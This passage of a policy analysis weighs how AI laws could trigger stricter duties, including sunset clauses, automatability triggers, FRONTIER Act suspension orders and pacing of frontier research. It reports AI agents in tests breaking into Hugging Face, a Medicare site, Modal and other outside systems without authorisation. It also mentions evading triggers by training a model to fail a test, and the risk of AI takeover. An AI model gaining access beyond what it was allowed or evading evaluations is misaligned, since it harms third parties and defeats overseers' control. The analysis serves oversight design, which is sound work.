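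A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win a second vote. Because 41 senators can usually block a bill, they can prevent the repeal of a permanent law, but they can also end a temporary one by blocking its renewal. Supporters who accept an expiry date therefore give up more than they may realise.

The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan split this risk between the two sides because its preemption of state laws and its federal audits would have expired together. Developers would then have faced new state laws, and safety groups would have lost the audits, so both had a reason to negotiate a renewal. If only the audits had expired, developers could have waited for them to end instead of negotiating.

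An expiry date also has to leave time to gather evidence. If Illinois had limited SB 315 to three years from the governor's signature, the law would end in July 2029, about eighteen months after the audit duty begins, and legislators would have seen one or two rounds of audits. Early expiry suits limits on what a company may release better than it suits reporting duties, because legislators need the reports to decide on renewal.

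### Waiting until compliance is cheap

A legislature can also make a duty take effect only when a condition is met. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI tools can do most of the work of complying with it. O'Keefe and Frazier, two lawyers who generally take opposite sides on how much to regulate AI, expect future AI systems to run safety tests, watch for incidents and draft reports far more cheaply than people can, so a rule that would be too expensive today might be reasonable later.

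Their example is a law that would fine anyone who exports the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover a model if training it took more than $10 million of computing and if it would either raise a non-expert's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or halve the cost. Testing for this now takes human experts, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would therefore start only a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could do the test. The tool would have to meet these conditions:

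- It wrongly clears no more than 1% of the models the law covers.
- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of the others.
- It costs at most $10,000 per model, and every covered company can buy it on fair terms.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

A compute threshold is meant to ensure that only rich companies pay for compliance, whereas this trigger would limit what any company pays. With this trigger, software firms would also know in advance that there will be a market for compliance tools.

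But it may be impossible to prove that a tool meets the accuracy condition. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to try it on about 300 of them without a miss. Nobody has 300 models that can help a novice engineer a pathogen, and building them for the purpose would be reckless. The Secretary would have to rely on judgment. O'Keefe and Frazier's wording allows this, but it would make the trigger much less precise than its percentages suggest.

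O'Keefe and Frazier admit that officials would find it hard to measure how much an AI tool saves. Some costs would also remain, because an AI agent working at a computer can't guard a data center, replace a test that needs human volunteers, or shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a company releases a model's weights. They also warn that someone could misuse the testing tool by training a model until the tool rated it as good at making pathogens.

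The most serious objection, which they raise themselves, is that dangerous models may arrive before compliance becomes cheap. Suppose that each is equally likely to happen at any time in the next three years, independently of the other. Dangerous models then arrive first half the time. If the law also starts the duty after twelve months, whether or not cheap compliance tools exist, the chance that dangerous models arrive before the duty starts drops to 28%. But there is then a two-in-three chance that companies will have to comply before it is cheap.

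Such a final date would also remove an incentive not to build compliance tools. The leading developers are among the companies best able to build them, but under a pure automatability trigger they would escape the rule for as long as nobody did. With a final date, they would want the tools ready in time. Even so, an automatability trigger suits expensive testing duties better than the rest of a frontier law. Companies can already write safety frameworks at modest cost, and officials shouldn't have to wait for cheaper software before they stop a dangerous model.

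### From disclosure to suspension

Legislatures can choose from a range of orders, each more intrusive than the last.

| Order | What the company must do | Whether it can release the model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and report incidents | Yes |
| Audit | Let an outsider check its claims | Yes, even after a bad report |
| Test before release | Submit the model and wait | After the test, if officials can't refuse |
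| Repair | Correct a stated weakness by a deadline | Depends on the order |
| Restriction | Keep the model from certain users or uses | Only within the limits |
| Suspension | Stop releasing, using or developing the model | No |

Orders further down the table do more damage if they are mistaken, so officials should need better evidence to issue them. Most of the American laws and proposals concentrate on disclosure and audits. The FRONTIER Act adds suspension but includes few measures between audits and suspension.

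The bill's emergency orders can be narrower than a full suspension. The Secretary of Commerce could bar a model from particular users or purposes, or allow it only with particular safeguards. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't evade the order by retraining the model under another name. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would do little about a model whose weights many other people had already downloaded.

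Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be months away. This would give the Secretary power over any model that could foreseeably contribute to a disaster. A developer would argue that "imminent" must also require the harm to be close, and a court would have to decide. If the developer won, the government would have to wait until a disaster was close before issuing a final order.

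Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly complains that officials would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones.

The bill's rules for the largest developers show the problem. They apply to companies that in the past three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about any weakness, and the verifier then has a week to say whether it thinks that is enough. If it isn't, the Under Secretary can order another assessment. The bill also calls for rules on "circumstances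 mandating corrective action" but doesn't describe those circumstances. It would be simpler to let the Under Secretary order a specific repair by a set date, with a daily fine for delay, without having to find that a catastrophe was near.

The European Commission can already act earlier, because Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets it ask a provider to restrict or recall a model without an emergency. The Commission can also discuss remedies with the provider first and make the provider's promises binding. But its power to restrict a model concerns access to the European market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, so an order against selling those models would not have stopped the attack. The FRONTIER Act's orders could also stop development and internal use.

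A second American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The department would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The bill would also require developers to keep a working way to shut their models down, and any law with a power to halt models needs the same requirement.

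Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that procedure. Without such a reference, a company could challenge a shutdown order from Homeland Security as unauthorised.

### A test that can't stop a release

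In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough experts and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

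The Institute for Security and Technology points out in its critique of OpenAI that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. For example, if companies submitted twelve models in a year and CAISI could evaluate only eight in time, the other four could go on sale without a completed test. The Institute contrasts OpenAI's plan with the one Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

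OpenAI's deadline resembles the sixty days that the FDA once had to object to a new drug. But the FDA could refuse approval during that time, as it did with thalidomide, while CAISI could only publish its concerns, so a developer could still have released an AI model that CAISI found comparably dangerous.

The blueprint would still make careless releases more costly. A company that ignored a published warning would have a weak defense if someone sued over the resulting harm. OpenAI also proposed that federal agencies refuse to use unevaluated models on their own systems, though a bad evaluation result would not disqualify a model.

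OpenAI's reason for the deadline is sound, since an underfunded agency could otherwise delay useful products for months. But if CAISI lacks the funds to finish a test on time, letting the model go ahead puts the public at risk. If the model is held back instead, the developer loses sales and has a strong reason to ask Congress to fund CAISI better. A compromise would let CAISI extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, if its early results showed a specific danger.

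### Four ways to slow the whole frontier

An order against one model does little about a danger that comes from the speed of the whole industry. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" the automation of AI research. They worried that companies would soon use AI to design its successors and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could check them. *How to pace the US frontier*, published that August by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes four ways the government could respond.

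The simplest response to a trigger is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing on serving outside customers and leave any remaining chips idle. AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap. Companies could still prepare training data in advance, and their engineers could find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

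The second option sets minimum shares of a company's computing for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving its models. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so the company would have to publish the results of its safety work and most of the code. If it used the safety share to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost while its competitors got the results for free. Auditors with wide access inside each company would check the shares.

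These floors would be a drastic change for some developers. Gan's figures for one company suggest that it spends at most 27% of its computing budget on serving paying customers. If its spending reflects how it uses its computing power, the company would have to devote more than two and a half times as much computing to outside customers as it does now, or leave chips idle. It would also have to stop buying AI-generated training data and stop training on customer data, since either would let it disguise development as serving customers.

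AI Futures Project also has doubts about the publication rule, because a developer might keep its best code and methods out of research it had to publish, making the safety work less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore begin with a safety share of about 5% and raise it only if the research proved useful without adding much to capabilities. It also expects fixed shares to slow development mostly while models are relatively weak, although a slowdown would be more valuable later.

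The third option is an age rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would usually get access to a model before the company could use it to build the next one. The rule would also delay any attempt by a model to shape its successor. AI Futures Project recommends adopting either this rule or the minimum shares, but not both.

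An age rule has more effect when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, a frontier model from nine months ago has about two-fifths the time horizon of today's best model. If they double every four months, it has about one-fifth. People who doubt that AI research will speed up might therefore accept the rule, because if they are right, the burden would be small. But auditors would have to decide when a model was helping with AI research, which might be hard when an engineer asks it to fix software that both the research and sales teams use.

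The fourth option limits risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's planned work, and the government would set a ceiling on the weighted average of their estimates. Companies could then choose the cheapest way to stay below the ceiling, such as a less efficient but safer design. AI Futures Project considers this the best system in principle and the hardest to run well.

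The group's example is a ceiling of 1% existential risk per company per month. The group assumes that full-speed development would have a 75% chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies at the ceiling would together reach a 40% risk in about 17 months. AI Futures Project calls the 1% ceiling enormously high compared with aviation's one-in-a-billion limit.

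A monthly ceiling also doesn't limit the total risk if the dangerous period grows longer. If slower development stretched that period to 30 months and all three companies stayed at 1% a month, the total risk would reach 60%. The government would have to lower the ceiling as the period grew longer, or cap each company's total risk. Either way, assessors would need to distinguish a monthly risk of 0.5% from one of 1% for an event that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues consider current risk estimates too unreliable even for much less demanding decisions.

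AI Futures Project presents these proposals as tentative. Its members spent less than a week on them and hope to have a better-tested version in a few months. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be clearly good today or only neutral to slightly good. They are confident that it should start around the time AI can fully replace human programmers. Their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Meanwhile, they would try a moderate version, such as a 5 to 20% share for published safety research, so that officials and auditors learn how to run it.

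They also estimate that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted, which limits how much delay controls in one country could achieve. Waiting for an international agreement could use up that time, but a domestic system might make an agreement easier to reach by showing that the checks work.

### Preparing the means without using them

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington policy group, examined the employees' request and reached a more cautious conclusion. It found good evidence that AI is taking over more research tasks, but much less evidence that this is making capabilities grow faster. Anthropic's tests suggested faster growth with its Mythos models, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP still thought the possible dangers were serious enough to justify preparation.

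Its version of pacing is an if-then rule. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that work to serving customers, developing new uses for AI, or making further automation safer. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today.

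Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations. Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. CAISI and the industry would develop technology for verifying how a data center uses its chips, and build one data center where outsiders could check everything. Other measures would strengthen defenses against cyberattacks and disease, and tighten export controls on chips and the machines that make them.

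IFP chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research proved harmless, and that wouldn't penalize careful companies. It also wanted to avoid creating an agency that a government could easily misuse. Several recommendations fit these criteria well. Verification tools, for instance, would help enforce AI Futures Project's minimum shares and would also help with an agreement between countries.

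However, IFP doesn't commit to ending this process with an order. A government that followed all 23 recommendations would understand the danger better and could offer incentives, but a company that refused them could carry on. Congress could fill this gap by enacting a narrow power in advance and leaving it unused until a threshold was crossed, though it would then have to create some of the apparatus that IFP hopes to avoid.

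### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger takes effect when a stated fact is established, such as a test score above a limit, while a discretionary one takes effect when an official decides to act. Officials can act very quickly when they want to, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, but an automatic trigger also works when they would rather do nothing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power belongs to a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss, so an administration opposed to new limits could leave it unused.

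Errors are a stronger argument for discretion. In the earlier example, a good test flagged 28 of 200 models, but 19 of those were safe. If a high score triggered automatic suspension, all 19 would be suspended. An official could look at other evidence first. The official might still be wrong, or might clear a dangerous model under pressure from its developer, but wouldn't have to repeat a known mistake.

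The danger of abuse, however, favors automatic rules. AI Futures Project argues that a rule about computing shares applies equally to every frontier company, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. A corrupt official might ignore a friendly company's violations, but that would be easier to prove than bias in a risk estimate. A legislature can still target one company by choosing a revenue threshold that only that company passes, but it has to do so in public, before it knows which company will later cause trouble.

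This danger isn't hypothetical, since a federal judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act has several protections against such treatment. An order must describe the dangerous activity, and a final order needs a written finding. At a hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Officials must also follow a timetable:

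| Day, at the latest | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 3 | Congressional committees receive a copy |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary holds the hearing and decides |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

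The weak point is the first 45 days. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review or suspend a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so an order of that length would have ended before an ordinary challenge could begin. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but six weeks without its newest model could badly hurt a company about to sell shares. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, only final ones.

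The requirement for technical evidence also has a gap. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has already published methods for making one, so a Secretary who published no methods could skip it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who would presumably know more about AI, but can overrule any objection. Congress could close the gap by requiring the department to publish its methods within a year.

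The bill would also stop officials from using another law to avoid these rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says no other federal action could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill's text applies this even to the president. But an official could give a different reason, so this clause would probably not have prevented the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, as it did.

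An automatic trigger would be easier for courts to review, because they would mainly check whether the measurement was correct. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could overturn a final order if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. A company would struggle to meet that test when the evidence is technical or partly secret, and the order would normally stay in force during the case. The judge would have to set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit, but the case could easily outlast the 90-day order.

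These differences favor combining an automatic step with an official's decision. A high test score could automatically start a second test and a two-week hold on wider release. To extend the hold, an official would need to issue a written finding, which a court could review immediately. The first step wouldn't depend on a politician's willingness to act, and a false alarm would delay a company by two weeks. An automatic trigger is enough for a reporting duty, since a mistake does little harm.

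### Lifting an order

An order is harder to end automatically than to start. A company can't usually bring a model back below a capability threshold without damaging the product, so an order that lasted until then might never end. The condition for lifting it should therefore be based on the model's safeguards. For example, the order could end once two independent teams have spent a month trying to get dangerous help from the model and failed.

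The FRONTIER Act handles this fairly well. Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it when the company meets them or when the imminent risk has passed. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a company's request to lift an order. Each renewal of a final order needs a new finding based on current facts, so it would be harder for the Secretary to keep an order in place out of spite than under an open-ended restriction.

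A company may still have good reason to obey an order it considers mistaken. Breaking the order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, which would be small for a developer like Anthropic, whose revenue averaged about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. But anyone who willfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

If an order stopped all internal use, the developer could not run the model to find and test a repair, or produce the evidence it needs to have the order lifted. The Secretary should therefore allow supervised testing on isolated computers from the first day.

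## Testing five possible triggers against 2025 and 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it possible to try out some triggers on a real event. Suppose that from January 2025 a law had imposed stricter duties on frontier developers once any of these things happened:

- Compute: a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Network attack: a model completes the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.
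- Time horizon: a model's time horizon reaches three hours at an 80% success rate.
- Break-in: an AI agent gets into another organisation's systems without permission, and nobody meant it to.
- Declaration: a developer announces that a model has reached the highest level of cyber risk in its own policy.

### When each trigger would have fired

The table gives the date of each event and the date public documents revealed it. The warning is the time from the second date to 11 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. A negative figure means the regulator would have found out too late.

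| Trigger | Event happened | Regulator could have known | Months of warning | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | By February 2025 | February 2025 | About 16 | Outside estimates |
| Network attack | Around April 2026 | 7 April 2026 at the earliest | At most 3.1 | Government test; date inferred from the model's announcement |
| Time horizon | By 8 May 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 2.1 | Independent estimate |
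| Break-in | April 2026 | 21 July 2026 | −0.3 | Company reports |
| Declaration | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | −1.7 | Company's own judgment |

### Early notice from compute

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing used to train AI models, counts xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI may not have passed the revenue test by then, but OpenAI certainly had. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 the same month, and Epoch AI treats it as similar in scale. Training comes before release, so a developer may have met the trigger before the hypothetical law took effect.

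These estimates are rough. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but calls this figure speculative and gives a likely range of half to twice the threshold. A regulator without the company's own records couldn't have determined whether the law covered that model.

Sixteen months is a long warning, but the regulator would have learned only that some very large models existed. It would also keep receiving the same alert, since Epoch AI projects about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

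A threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would produce fewer alerts, but it might have produced none before the attack. A training run of that size would need at least 200,000 chips, according to an Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Developers had meanwhile found ways to improve their models with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that GPT-5 used less because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training.

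OpenAI's spending on computing for research still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed $1 billion spending test would therefore have covered the company from the day the law took effect.

### Two tests of one model

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would have set off both capability triggers. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as the first model to finish the simulated attack, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The post mentions the model's announcement on 7 April, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so the result can't have been public before then.

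A law would have to define completion carefully. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance was still improving at that limit, so a bigger budget might turn a failure into a success. Developers also keep changing their models. In the institute's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

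The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody defended the network and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks.

METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May, according to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that its 80% time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so the ability may have existed four and a half months before the attack, but the regulator would have had only two months' notice.

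Some of that delay is hard to avoid. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't promise to cover every release. On 8 May it had no figure for GPT-5.5.

Mythos Preview's six-minute margin above three hours is also small compared with METR's revisions to its estimates. A 4% reduction would have put the model below three hours. METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% in January, when it changed its set of tasks, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains a March correction of up to 20%.

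A two-hour trigger would have fired on the same day, because the longest 80% time horizon on 20 April was 1.5 hours. It would also have been more robust, because Mythos Preview would have scored about two and a half hours even if its result were cut by 20%.

Forecasts might have led legislators to expect more time. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute between 20 April and 11 May gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the best model by the end of 2026.

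### Break-ins that nobody reported

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the public first learned that nobody had intended it. Other break-ins had met the condition by then.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest break-in by the company's models to April. Anthropic found the break-ins on 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. By 30 July it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. An official monitor wouldn't have helped, because the OECD's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), has the same date as Anthropic's announcement.

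Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified the three incidents within two days. If a law had required monthly reviews like this one and a report within 72 hours of any discovery, the regulator could have heard about the April incidents by early June, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But when Anthropic did its review in July, it knew what to look for, and an earlier review might have missed the incidents.

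OpenAI also had earlier signs. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The June entry on Medicare is the Australian case.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | An agent uses a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for a file | 59 |
| About 26 May | Agents use six exposed tokens; an internal team sees an agent reach the internet without permission | 46 |
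| 18 June | An agent gets into a Medicare statistics site | 23 |
| 27 June | Security staff trace suspicious network scanning to a test and let the test continue | 14 |
| 5 July | Staff discover an administrator-level break-in on the server that supplies the agents' software | 6 |
| 9 July | An agent runs its own code in a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company | 2 |

The token use in May would probably have met the trigger, though OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July attack. It is also unclear whether any employee noticed the tokens at the time. The internal team that saw the unauthorised internet access may not have known about the tokens, and its observation didn't reach everyone who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand the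 significance of the agents' messages to one another.

The events of 27 June and 5 July happened on OpenAI's own systems, so a trigger limited to third parties' systems would not have applied to them. If the law had also covered a developer's own systems, a 72-hour deadline starting on 27 June would have required a report by 30 June, eleven days before the attack.

Without the words "nobody meant it to", the trigger would have fired in 2025, when hackers used Claude to break into other organisations. That would have given more warning, but about criminals misusing a model, which calls for different safeguards.

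### A declaration after the event

OpenAI declared Astra Critical more than seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began. Even the doubts it announced on 7 August came almost four weeks after the start of the attack, though OpenAI had formed them only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Tarre (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that Astra wasn't involved in that attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The research model had already exploited unknown flaws at OpenAI and Hugging Face. It's debatable whether those count as "many well-protected systems", but OpenAI calls Astra the first model at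 that level, so it hadn't declared the research model Critical.

A trigger set at OpenAI's next level down, High, would have fired in February 2026, when the company applied that level to GPT-5.3-Codex. The regulator would have had about five months' warning instead of none.

### False alarms, evasion and cost

| Trigger | False alarms | How a company could avoid it | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
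| Compute | Very common | Count compute narrowly or stay just under the limit | Low if the company reports its own figure |
| Network attack | Occasional | Refuse the institute access or train the model to fail the test | Up to a billion tokens for ten attempts |
| Time horizon | Occasional | Keep the model internal | At least a week or two of specialists' time |
| Break-in | Common if minor access counts | Keep poor records or leave them unread | Regular review of what agents did |
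| Declaration | Rare | Postpone the decision | Very little beyond the company's existing tests |

These ratings are judgments, and the evidence for them is uneven. Mythos Preview was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so its results could count as a false alarm. But a later model, Mythos 5, published malicious software during one of Anthropic's tests, and the software ran on 15 outside systems.

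Anthropic blames its incidents mainly on an internet connection that its testers didn't know was open. In the other two incidents, its models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. A much less capable model might have done the same damage, so even a well-chosen capability trigger could miss such failures. A duty to check that test environments are sealed would address them regardless of how the model scores on capability tests.

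Another gap is the testing of internal models. METR publishes its measurements only once a model is public, and the institute needs the developer's consent to test an internal model. The hypothetical law would need to require tests of internal models before developers let them run with reduced safeguards.

### Requiring one condition or two

A legislature could require several conditions before the stricter duties begin. This reduces false alarms but costs time.

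| Conditions required, out of five | Date known | Months of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | February 2025 | About 16 |
| Any two | 7 April 2026 at the earliest | At most 3.1 |
| Any three | 8 May 2026 | 2.1 |
| Any four | 21 July 2026 | −0.3 |
| All five | 1 September 2026 | −1.7 |

The two-condition rule is weaker than it looks because the compute condition would have stayed met after February 2025, so any one of the other conditions would have been enough to start the duties. It makes more sense to use compute to decide which companies the law covers and count only the other four conditions as triggers.

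Suppose each of those four independently has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year. A rule that requires any one of them would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of a false alarm that year, while a rule that requires two would have a 5% chance. In 2026, requiring two instead of one would have reduced the warning from at most 3.1 months to 2.1, which seems reasonable given how much it lowers the chance of a false alarm.

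But the conditions aren't independent. Mythos Preview met both the network and time-horizon conditions, and a model that is good at long software tasks will often be good at hacking too. If those two conditions always gave false alarms together, the two-condition rule would have about an 11% chance of a false alarm. A legislature could get more protection against false alarms by requiring different kinds of evidence, such as one test result and one incident, but based on the public dates, that rule would have come into effect only on 21 July.

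The law must also say which developers a trigger binds. Anthropic's model met the two capability conditions, but OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. If the duties had applied only to the developer whose model met both conditions, they might not have covered OpenAI in time. One developer's result could instead trigger inexpensive duties for every frontier company and heavier duties for that developer alone.

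Two or three months would have been enough time for some useful duties to take effect. OpenAI says safeguards it already used on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Anthropic says checking all internet connections before its tests and monitoring the logs during them might have prevented its own incidents. But a new system of independent audits couldn't have started in that time. A hold on public releases wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI was testing the models internally.

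### Hindsight and a single incident

Anyone who chooses triggers in December 2026 already knows what happened. A three-hour limit looks well judged because Mythos Preview scored slightly above it in May, but METR's result would not have triggered a limit of 3 hours and 15 minutes.

One attack is also a very small sample. A trigger that fired on a random day in 2025 or 2026 would have a 76% chance of firing before 11 July 2026, because that much of the two years had already passed. With five such triggers, there is a 91% chance that at least three would fire in time. The three successes in the table therefore don't show that those triggers can detect danger.

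Companies would also have behaved differently under the law. OpenAI might have isolated its agents better or put off declaring Astra Critical. Anthropic might not have let the institute test Mythos Preview if a high score could bring new duties. A legal duty to report break-ins could have led companies to search their records sooner, while the threat of a halt might have made some reluctant to search.

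The ranking also depends on the type of harm. Three of the five triggers deal directly with hacking, so they were more likely to warn of this attack than of a different kind of disaster. If someone had used a chatbot to prepare a biological weapon, the network-attack and break-in triggers would probably have given no relevant warning.
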